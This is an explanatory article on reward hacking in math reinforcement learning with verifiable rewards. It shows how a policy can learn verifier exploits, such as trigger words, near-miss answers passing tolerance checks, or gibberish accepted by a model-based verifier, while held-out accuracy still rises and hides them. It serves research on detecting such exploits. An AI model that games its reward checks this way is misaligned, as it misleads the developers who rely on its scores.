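# Why rising held-out math accuracy does not rule out learned verifier exploits

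## What do training reward and held-out accuracy measure in math reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. In mathematics, the check usually compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that replaced the model that predicts human preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a verification function. The approach spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek-AI trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

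Developers track training reward and held-out accuracy during a run of this kind. Training reward is the average reward the check assigns on the training problems. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems not used in training. When both rise, developers often conclude that the model is learning mathematics rather than exploiting the check.

### One problem through a training step

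In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answer is 79.637. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to each sum, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. Egashira and colleagues drew four rollouts per problem, and DeepSeek-AI drew 16.

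An answer extractor then searches each rollout for its final answer. DeepSeek-AI required the policy to put the answer in a set format, such as inside a box, to make the search reliable. The verifier normalises the extracted answer, for example by removing stray spaces and converting notation to a standard form. It then compares the result with the reference. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

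Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these rewards into a learning signal called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the group is the set of rollouts on the same problem. The advantage measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's spread. The update makes tokens more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the size of the change. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the group gives no signal about which was better.

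Suppose four rollouts on the sum above end as shown below. In this invented example, both verifiers read only boxed answers. The strict verifier requires an exact match, while the tolerant one accepts any number within 1 percent of the reference, a fault similar to one that Egashira and colleagues deliberately built into a verifier. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Final answer | Correct? | Strict verifier | Tolerant verifier | Faultless check |
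|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637, boxed | yes | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) |
| 79.637, no box | yes | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) | 1 (+1) |
| 79.647, boxed | no | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1) | 0 (−1) |
| −33.054, boxed | no | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1) |
| Average reward | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the strict verifier, GRPO discourages a correct answer without a box as strongly as a wildly wrong one. With the tolerant verifier, it reinforces a near miss as strongly as the right answer. The tolerant verifier still gives the same average reward as a faultless check, because its two wrong verdicts cancel out. GRPO's only information about correctness is the reward, so it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

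### Verifier errors and the oracle reward

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the probability of a reward given a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate is the probability of no reward given a right answer. Here, an answer counts as right if the final result is correct, even if the derivation is faulty, although a stricter designer could call that a false positive.

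Training reward includes any credit the verifier gives to wrong answers and leaves out right answers that it rejects. The oracle reward is the average that the same rollouts would earn from a correct, or much more reliable, check. For decimal sums, a program can compute it exactly. For competition problems, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o as the oracle to judge responses to 1,000 training problems at each saved stage of a run. On a separate sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it is a good but imperfect approximation to the truth.

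Rule-based verifiers, one of the two main kinds, apply hand-written tests of equality. Huang and colleagues ran three popular ones on responses from an open 32-billion-parameter model and found that over 99 percent of the answers the rules accepted were correct (precision). Average recall was only 86 percent, so the rules rejected about one correct answer in seven. Typical examples are answers in a different unit, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours".

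A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer agrees with the reference. It can recognise equivalences that nobody wrote a rule for, but it tends to make the more dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on one benchmark in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Some developers combine the two by sending the model only the answers that the rules reject. In Huang and colleagues' static tests, this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98 percent.

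High precision is evidence in favour of rule-based verifiers, but it is limited. Precision depends on which wrong answers are in the sample, and the responses in this test came from a model that had not spent thousands of updates being rewarded by the same verifier. Implementations also differ widely. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of math verifiers, found that the rate at which they accept mathematically equivalent forms of the reference answer varied by 41 points between configurations. The audit also tested wrong answers that missed the reference by exactly one, and the verifiers accepted them in 16.0 percent of 1,287 verdicts. Gupta and Joshi attribute these errors to a chain of checks that accepts off-by-one answers whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

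### Who marks the held-out problems

Held-out accuracy also depends on a checker. The grader, the program or model that marks the held-out answers, may be the same software as the verifier or something else. Three benchmarks supply most of the problems:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for secondary-school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A year's two papers hold only 30 problems, so one problem moves the score by more than three points, and researchers usually average over many attempts.

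The room for improvement differs greatly between these benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based verifier, its score rose from 88.2 to 92.8 percent on GSM8K, from 64.6 to 80.0 percent on MATH-500, and from 0.3 to 15.3 percent on the 2024 AIME.

Holding out problems guards against memorising training answers, but not against a fault that the grader shares with the verifier. If a policy learns to write something that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the same code grades the test, the exploit can raise both training reward and held-out accuracy. A separate grader makes this less likely, provided that it does not have the same weakness, but it also makes the score depend partly on the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, by up to 10 points. They recommend that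 researchers name the evaluation grader separately from the training verifier, which many papers do not do clearly.

### What counts as a learned exploit

A learned exploit is a behaviour that earns reward for wrong answers and that training has made more frequent. A verifier can therefore have false positives that the policy has not learned to exploit. The off-by-one fault, for example, exists before training starts, and an untrained model will sometimes benefit from it by accident. It becomes the basis of a learned exploit only if training makes the policy produce rewarded near misses more often.

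A policy cannot learn to exploit random verifier errors. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, once the correctness of the answer is fixed, it does not depend on the problem or the response. For example, if a verifier accepts one in five wrong answers at random, no way of writing a wrong answer makes it more likely to be accepted, so the false-positive rate stays the same. (Accuracy can rise even under purely random rewards, but this is not exploitation.) A systematic error depends on features of the problem or the response, such as a keyword or closeness to the right number, and the policy may learn to produce the feature that triggers it.

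Even a systematic verifier error can remain unexploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming case in which leaky test suites accepted some incorrect code. This inflated the training reward, but the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps. By the definition used here, this is verifier error, not a learned exploit. The policy also has to happen to produce outputs that trigger the error often enough for the reward to reinforce them, so the same fault may be harmful with some models but not others.

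The false-positive rate alone can mislead because it can rise without any increase in rewarded errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 rollouts from the base model (the model before the run) are wrong and the verifier accepts 4 of those 80, a rate of 5 percent. If only 20 of 100 are wrong after training and the verifier still accepts 4, the rate rises to 20 percent, perhaps only because the policy now solves the problems on which its mistakes used to be obvious. A fairer test compares rewarded wrong answers on the same problems before and after training.

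### The inference from two rising curves

The reasoning from rising reward and rising accuracy to an honest policy takes two steps:

1. Rising held-out accuracy shows that the policy has become better at mathematics.
2. Becoming better at mathematics shows that the policy is not gaming the verifier.

Either step can fail without the other. The first fails if the score rises for a reason other than better mathematics. The second fails if a policy learns to solve more problems but still earns reward by exploiting the verifier on some problems it cannot solve.

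People have decent reasons for relying on the inference all the same. One is experience with learned reward models, which score answers by imitating human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy optimises such a model too hard. They let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment, trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

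R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. The coefficient α governs the early gain and β the later loss, and the curve peaks where log d equals α/β − 1.

DeepSeek-AI saw the same pattern in practice with a learned reward model for helpfulness, where the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. More preference data reduces the problem only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best attainable gold reward grew only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of that number. Anyone who has learned to recognise reward hacking by a fall in true performance will be reassured when held-out accuracy keeps rising.

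The other reason is that exact answer matching looks hard to cheat. A wrong number does not match the reference, however persuasive the reasoning behind it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) contrasts this with a learned reward model, an approximation in which a policy can find holes. This is why DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a paper about faulty verifiers in another domain, still states this belief: "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact."

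Other sources make the case more carefully. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, says simple accuracy rewards leave little room for hacking but warns that rules can fail in corner cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR but names one remaining failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct, which is the failure at issue here.

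Neither reason quite establishes the second step. The evidence on verifiers suggests that exploits of exact matching should be rare, but that would hold whether accuracy was rising or flat. The evidence on overoptimisation comes from learned reward models, and even there the gold score rises before it falls. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy. Some of that gap may come from selecting on noise in the proxy's scores, but it already exists before the gold score peaks, while true performance is still improving.

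## How can accuracy rise while a policy learns to exploit its verifier?

Training reward combines credit for right answers with credit for wrong ones, and a policy can earn more of both during the same run.

### Splitting the reward into right and wrong answers

Let a be the true accuracy of the rollouts, meaning the share whose final answer is right. Let m be the verifier's false-negative rate and f its false-positive rate. The verifier accepts a fraction 1 − m of the right answers, which contribute a(1 − m) to the average reward. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the rollouts, and the verifier accepts a fraction f of those. The training reward R is the sum:

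R = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

This holds for any verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1, because every rewarded rollout is either right or wrong. A perfect check has m = f = 0, so the oracle reward of the same rollouts is a.

In the following invented run, the policy gets better at mathematics and also learns an exploit.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, a | 0.50 | 0.65 |
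| False-negative rate, m | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False-positive rate, f | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Reward from right answers, a(1 − m) | 0.475 | 0.6175 |
| Reward from wrong answers, (1 − a)f | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Training reward, R | 0.485 | 0.6875 |
| Share of reward paid for wrong answers | about 2% | about 10% |

True accuracy rises by 15 points, while rewarded wrong answers rise from 1 in 100 rollouts to 7 in 100. Because rewarded mistakes became more common, the drop in total mistakes explains only part of the rise in f.

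The exploit does not stop the learning because right answers still pay much better. After training, a right answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.20. The difference between these two figures is J = 1 − m − f, and the formula can be rewritten to show its role:

R = f + Ja

If m and f stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds J points of reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of RLVR with noisy verifiers, predicts that verifier errors mostly slow learning as long as J is positive. Its experiments on programming tasks reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0. In the invented run, J starts at 0.93, so with fixed error rates a 15-point gain in accuracy would have added about 14 points of reward. The reward rose by about 20 points, and the other 6 came from the increase in f. J is still 0.75 at the end, well above zero.

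### Independent and shared graders

Whether the exploit shows up in held-out accuracy depends on the grader. A grader has error rates of its own, m′ and f′, so the score it gives is a(1 − m′) + (1 − a)f′. Suppose that the policy behaves on the held-out problems exactly as it does on the training problems. Three graders would then score the same two models as follows:

| Grader | Before | After | Gain |
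|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and independent | 50.0% | 65.0% | 15.0 points |
| Independent, but rejects 14% of right answers | 43.0% | 55.9% | 12.9 points |
| Same code as the verifier | 48.5% | 68.75% | 20.25 points |

The exact grader measures the improvement correctly but gives no information about f. Its score would have been 65 percent whether the verifier rewarded 2 percent of the wrong answers or all of them. The stricter grader understates the gain and doesn't detect the exploit either.

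With the shared grader, the exploit itself raises reported accuracy. If the policy had learned no mathematics, and a had stayed at 0.50 while f rose from 0.02 to 0.20, reported accuracy would still have risen by 9 points.

Verifiers and graders often share code. Huang and colleagues note that the Qwen team wrote its math checker for evaluation and that another group later adopted it as a training verifier. AgentScope's `trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval` module provides a training reward function that is a simplified version of the official evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models. This reuse is convenient and does no harm unless the code has a flaw that the policy can exploit. Huang and colleagues avoided the overlap in their own rule-based run by training with Hugging Face's checker and basing their evaluation script on Qwen's.

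A separate, stricter grader can also have faults. In programming, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined an extended test suite that was supposed to be more reliable. For one task, a buggy reference solution had supplied the expected outputs, and those outputs were wrong in 48 of the 102 added tests. The choice of scorer can also change measured accuracy without any exploit. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shifted the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen3 base models by about 80 points by changing only the scorer.

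### Why the gap between reward and accuracy is ambiguous

An obvious way to look for an exploit is to compare training reward with accuracy and watch for reward pulling ahead. On the same rollouts, the gap is

R − a = (1 − a)f − am

The gap between the verifier's pass rate and true accuracy can rise either because the verifier accepts more wrong answers or because it rejects fewer right ones.

A policy with a = 0.60 and f = 0.02 earns a reward of 0.524 when its verifier rejects 14 percent of right answers (m = 0.14), the average that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based checkers. If the policy then learns to write its answers in a form that the verifier can parse, and m falls to 0.02, the reward rises 7.2 points to 0.596 with no exploit and no better mathematics. If m instead stays at 0.14 and an exploit raises f from 0.02 to 0.20, the reward also rises to 0.596, and accuracy is the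 same in both runs.

m could plausibly fall this way, because many false negatives have trivial causes. Esther Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* traced 93 percent of one checker's wrongful rejections to whitespace and punctuation. The checker accepted "1/2" but rejected "1/2." with a full stop. A policy that drops the full stop earns more reward for the same mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to put answers in a box so that a checker would accept them, and others that answered in Chinese to get past a verifier that rejected English.

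The false-negative rate can also rise during a run and hide an exploit. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. In the first invented run, an increase in m from 0.05 to about 0.15 would have cancelled the extra reward from the higher f almost exactly, so reward would have tracked accuracy as if neither error rate had changed.

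When R is greater than a on the same rollouts, the verifier must be rewarding some wrong answers, and these false positives must make up at least R − a of all rollouts. At the end of the first invented run, this lower bound is 3.75 rollouts in 100, while the true figure is 7. The bound does not show whether training caused the false positives.

Developers usually compare training reward with accuracy on a different set of problems, so the gap between them also reflects the difference in difficulty. The model that Huang and colleagues trained with a rule-based verifier scored far higher on GSM8K than on the AIME, so the same training reward could look suspiciously high next to its AIME score and unremarkable next to its GSM8K score. The verifier's errors also vary between problem sets. Hugging Face's checker recognised 95 percent of right answers on the MATH training problems but only 88 percent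 on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. Even a change in the gap over time is hard to interpret, because a policy may improve faster on the training problems than on the test problems.

### Where GRPO reinforces exploits most

GRPO's advantage formula favours exploits most strongly on problems that the policy cannot solve. If the verifier accepts k of the G rollouts in a group, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Each accepted rollout then has the advantage

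A = √((G − k)/k)

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that an accepted rollout's advantage depends only on the counts of accepted and rejected rollouts, not on how the policy reached the answer. In a group of eight with one accepted rollout, that rollout's advantage is √7, or about 2.65. With seven accepted, each gets about 0.38, and with all eight accepted, the advantage is zero.

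When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, how strongly GRPO reinforces it depends on how many other rollouts in the group are accepted. If the policy nearly always solves the problem, six or seven of the other rollouts are accepted right answers, and the wrong answer gets the same small positive advantage as they do, or zero if all eight rollouts are accepted. If the policy never solves the problem, the wrong answer may be the only accepted rollout. It then gets an advantage of 2.65, while the seven rejected attempts get -0.38 each, including any that were close to a real solution.

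An exploit on such a problem does not lower accuracy, because accuracy there is already zero and any reward is a false positive. Suppose a fifth of the problems are too hard for the policy to solve, and it gets a wrong answer accepted on 35 percent of its attempts at them. That would produce all 7 points of undeserved reward in the first invented run, while the policy kept improving on the other four-fifths.

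The advantages of 2.65 and 0.38 are for single rollouts. The total upward push is the same in both groups, because seven advantages of 0.38 also add up to 2.65, but the lone accepted rollout receives all of it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that the total push is largest when the verifier accepts half the group. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in these two cases are 0.875 and 0.125. The ratio is still seven to one, but the advantage can no longer grow without limit as acceptance becomes rarer.

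A rare behaviour also has to occur before GRPO can reinforce it. If the verifier accepts each rollout with probability p, the chance that a group contains both accepted and rejected rollouts is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

which is roughly Gp when p is small, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. An exploit that succeeds once in 100 attempts gives a signal in about 8 percent of groups of eight. One that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts does so in less than 1 percent, and one that the policy never samples gets no reinforcement at all. Hard problems can therefore stay silent for a long time. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes prompts on which whole groups fail for many consecutive steps before switching abruptly from unsolved to solved. If the verifier has a flaw within the policy's reach, the first accepted rollout on such a problem could be a false positive,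 and the jump in reward would look the same.

A training set may contain many such problems. On the hard problems used in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent, even when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The unsolved problems are an opportunity for exploits, though the figure doesn't measure how often a policy finds one.

Direct evidence that the size of the advantage matters comes from lucky guesses, which have the right final answer and so are not false positives. Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO's count-dependent advantage with one that gives every accepted rollout the same weight. Across eight benchmarks, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6 percent with the new rule and 34.2 percent with GRPO. Much of the improvement was on multiple-choice tests, where guesses are more likely to be right, while the MATH-500 score fell by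 3 points. This fits the idea that GRPO over-rewards rare successes however they arise, but the support is weak because another variant, DAPO, reached 36.3 percent without this change.

The argument that exploits do not lower accuracy also assumes that the policy uses them only on problems it cannot solve. The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so a habit that GRPO reinforces on hard problems may spread to easier ones. If the policy solves a problem 60 percent of the time and a trick passes the verifier every time, the trick earns more reward on average than an honest attempt, and true accuracy on that problem will tend to fall. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes exploits that left accuracy on a plateau and others that destroyed it.

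### Natural false positives in exact-answer checkers

A policy can't exploit a verifier that has no false positives, and rule-based checking in mathematics is usually defended on the grounds that it has none. Xin's audit tested that claim by altering reference answers in ways that leave no doubt about the correct verdict. For example, adding a full stop keeps an answer right, while adding 1 to a whole number makes it wrong. The audit applied 43 such changes to 4,990 reference answers, about two-fifths of which were synthetic, and ran the altered answers through four checkers.

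Three of the four rejected every off-by-one answer. The fourth had the 16.0 percent acceptance rate mentioned earlier. It accepted all 206 off-by-one answers for references of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 for references below 10,000.

The cause is a single setting, the checker's relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The checker compares the two answers as strings, then as numbers, and then symbolically. The numerical step accepts any answer within 0.01 percent of the reference. An answer that is off by 1 therefore passes whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. When the reference is 1,000,000, every whole number within 100 of it passes.

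Xin calls the checker with this flaw a reference cascade and counts it among four widely used implementations. Grading code adapted from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation scripts uses the same 10⁻⁴ tolerance. To allow for percentages, it also accepts numbers 100 times too large or too small, so 500 passes when the reference is 5.

A policy would gain only a limited amount from the off-by-one flaw. Its answer must be within 0.01 percent of the correct one, which usually means solving most of the problem and then slipping or rounding at the end. The flaw also works only on problems with large answers. AIME answers stop at 999, so a wrong whole number could never pass there, even if the same verifier graded the test. Xin trained no models, so the audit shows that a policy could exploit the flaw, but not that any policy has. Egashira and colleagues did train policies, using a verifier to which they had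 deliberately added a relative tolerance, and the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1.

Xin's results are compatible with the precision above 99 percent that Huang and colleagues measured for common rule-based checkers. Two of the three checkers that passed Xin's off-by-one test are configurations of Hugging Face's library, which Huang and colleagues also tested. Its precision in their tests ranged from 98.8 to 99.9 percent, depending on the problem set. For this fault, the audit supports the library's good reputation.

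Precision, a(1 − m)/R, differs from the false-positive rate f because it depends on the share of right answers in the sample. For a checker with 99 percent precision that rejects 14 percent of right answers, f is about 3.5 percent if 80 percent of the sample is right, but about 0.2 percent if only 20 percent is. Neither figure accounts for training, which can turn rare answers that trigger a flaw in the checker into common ones.

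Evidence from training is therefore more informative than static precision. When Huang and colleagues trained with Hugging Face's checker, the training reward stayed close to the reward that GPT-4o assigned as the oracle. That counts against a large exploit in that run, although GPT-4o is imperfect and the average rewards can stay close even when the checker rewards a few errors. The result also covers only one checker and one 7-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger policy might find flaws that this one didn't.

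## Has an exploit been seen to grow alongside real improvement?

Exploits have been seen to grow alongside real improvement, most clearly in arithmetic experiments where researchers planted the verifier fault themselves and could check every rollout exactly. The evidence is weaker for faults that nobody planted. At least one policy has improved at competition mathematics and learned an exploit in the same run, but whether the two happened at the same time is less certain.

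### Planted faults in an exact verifier

Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that makes no mistakes on decimal sums and added faults to it. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They set the difficulty so that each model started near 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with the exact verifier. Each of the 32,000 training problems appeared only once, so the exact verifier's reward on each batch also measures accuracy on problems new to the model.

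They describe four outcomes by the shape of the oracle reward curve:

- Ideal: the verifier makes almost no errors, and true accuracy climbs to its normal ceiling.
- Delay: accuracy lags behind the ideal curve but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: accuracy rises and then settles well below the ideal level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, often to near zero.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. With a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen still reached 82.2 percent on 500 fresh test problems, compared with 85.6 percent with the exact verifier. Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses. One faulty verifier accepted answers close to the reference, another accepted any response containing "Certainly", and a third accepted any response containing "python".

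| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts answers within 10 percent of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The words "Certainly" and "python" both earned the reward regardless of the answer, but different habits came with each. In the "Certainly" runs, the policy learned to open its response with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. In the "python" runs, it learned to write something that looked like a program and to invent the program's output.

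With "Certainly", true accuracy tripled while the policy learned an exploit that worked on every problem. The tolerance runs give a better idea of the timing. Their false-positive rate was near 1 by about step 50, so J, the reward for each extra point of accuracy, was close to zero and learning stalled. Most of the improvement therefore probably came early, while the policy was learning the exploit. At the end, about 31% of Qwen's answers were still wrong, and nearly all of those would have earned full reward.

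Some of this rise may not be new skill at arithmetic. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was 1 during training. When Egashira and colleagues lowered it to 0.6, the untrained Qwen model scored 53.3 percent. A model could therefore gain a good deal just by learning to pick its most likely answers more often. This is less of a concern for OLMo, which scored 28.3 percent untrained at the lower temperature and 54.3 percent after training with the "Certainly" fault.

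The pattern of plateau and collapse held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Two other training algorithms gave similar results.

### Which exploits leave accuracy standing

To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y_i), summed over the outputs y_i in S_t

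S_t is the set of outputs that contain the pattern, and A*(y_i) is the advantage that output y_i would receive from an exact verifier. C(t) is positive if outputs with the pattern tend to be better than the others in their group and negative if they tend to be worse.

In an invented group of four rollouts, two are right and two are wrong. An exact verifier gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If the pattern appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.33. A faulty verifier that rewards the pattern would mostly reinforce right answers in the first case and wrong answers in the second.

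They tested the idea on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases, each serving as the trigger in its own training run. All the phrases appeared in between 5 and 15 percent of the untrained model's outputs. Four of them show the range of results:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
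| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because correct answers also earned reward and seldom contained them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were initially rare, because the policy learned them together with correct working.

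Among the triggers that start out rare, training favours those that occur with right answers. These are the ones that let accuracy rise, which is a problem for anyone who uses accuracy as a warning sign. The evidence is a trend across single runs, 18 of which hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps, so it suggests what usually happens, but there may be exceptions.

The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect. With the tolerance fault, the same model did worse than the base models. Its accuracy collapsed at almost every tolerance tried and plateaued only at 0.0001, the same setting that caused the off-by-one fault in Xin's audit. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

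The number of errors the verifier makes before training also does not predict the damage. Halving the tolerance interval, so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the reference, reduced its mistakes on the untrained model's answers. Training still went worse than with the full interval, especially for OLMo, probably because the verifier now rewarded a consistent overestimate or underestimate.

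### An exact check on every tenth step

The most direct evidence comes from runs in which Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier on only one step in ten and a faulty one on the rest. For the faults that had caused a plateau, this mostly turned the plateau into a delay, and true accuracy approached the level of the clean run. In most of these cases, the false-positive rate on the faulty verifier's steps still went to 1.

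GRPO's advantage formula helps explain how an exploit and real improvement can occur together. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the faulty verifier accepts all of them, so the advantages are zero and nine steps in ten provide no learning signal. On the tenth step, the exact verifier rewards only right answers, so the policy learns arithmetic. That step does little to remove the trigger, because the trigger appears in both right and wrong answers and so is reinforced in some rollouts and discouraged in others.

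A developer tracking held-out accuracy in such a run would see it rise somewhat slowly but otherwise look healthy, even though the policy had an exploit that earned full reward for every mistake whenever the faulty verifier was grading. This is a counterexample to the second step of the inference, that getting better at mathematics shows a policy is not gaming the verifier.

The remedy was much weaker against the "python" fault. With an exact check every tenth step, accuracy still collapsed, but more slowly. Preventing the collapse required an exact check every second step.

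Accuracy can also approach the clean level without any exact checks if the verifier's fault is hard to trigger. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted wrong answers only when the response's length fell within a certain interval. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the gains in accuracy were only delayed. With wider intervals, which were easier to hit, the rate rose to around 0.5 and accuracy levelled off sooner.

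All of this evidence comes from one kind of arithmetic problem and from faults the experimenters chose. It shows that an exploit and real improvement can coexist, but not how often they do with ordinary verifiers.

### A fine-tuned verifier on competition mathematics

Huang and colleagues report a case where nobody planted the fault. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a widely used set of math problems, with eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems per step. In some runs, a model-based verifier rechecked answers that the rule-based verifier had rejected.

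One of these second verifiers was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o. The fine-tuning worked by ordinary measures. On answers that the rules had rejected, average precision rose from 68 to 73 percent and recall from 49 to 62 percent.

The policy exploited this improved verifier. Training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's oracle reward until about step 450, then rose sharply above it. Towards the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply, benchmark accuracy dropped and training collapsed. Most of the exploits were answers with no mathematical content, either a single symbol or a long string of gibberish.

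The best checkpoint (saved stage) of the same run nevertheless looked good:

| | Base model | Rules only | Rules plus fine-tuned verifier (exploited) | Rules plus the same verifier before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.3 |

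At its best held-out average, the exploited run was 14.6 points above the base model and slightly ahead of the run that used only rules, in which Huang and colleagues found no sign of hacking. A developer who chose between the two runs by that measure would have picked the one that ended in an exploit.

These averages do not establish that accuracy was still rising while the exploit grew. Since training reward and oracle reward agreed closely until about step 450, the safest reading is that the policy first became better at mathematics and the exploit grew later. Training reward surged before oracle reward fell steeply, so the exploit may have spread for a while before accuracy suffered much. A small exploit could also have existed before step 450 without noticeably separating the two averages.

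A second run, on the harder Skywork-OR1 problems, followed a similar course. Training reward diverged from the oracle at about step 400. The best checkpoint averaged 55.5 percent, still far above the base model's 41.0 percent, but this time the exploited run did worse than the rule-based run, which reached 58.7 percent.

On general science questions, the exploit grew without real improvement. Training reward diverged from the oracle after about 200 steps, and the gap grew to around 0.2. The best score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 35.9 percent, slightly below the base model's 36.4 percent.

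For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained with a verifier that outputs a verdict directly, without written reasoning that a strange answer could disrupt. The gap between training reward and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004, and AIME accuracy rose from 6.9 percent at step 50 to 21.7 percent at step 550. Accuracy also rose in the exploited run, so comparing training reward with oracle reward distinguished the two runs, while the rise in accuracy alone could not.

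### When the exploit takes the place of the answer

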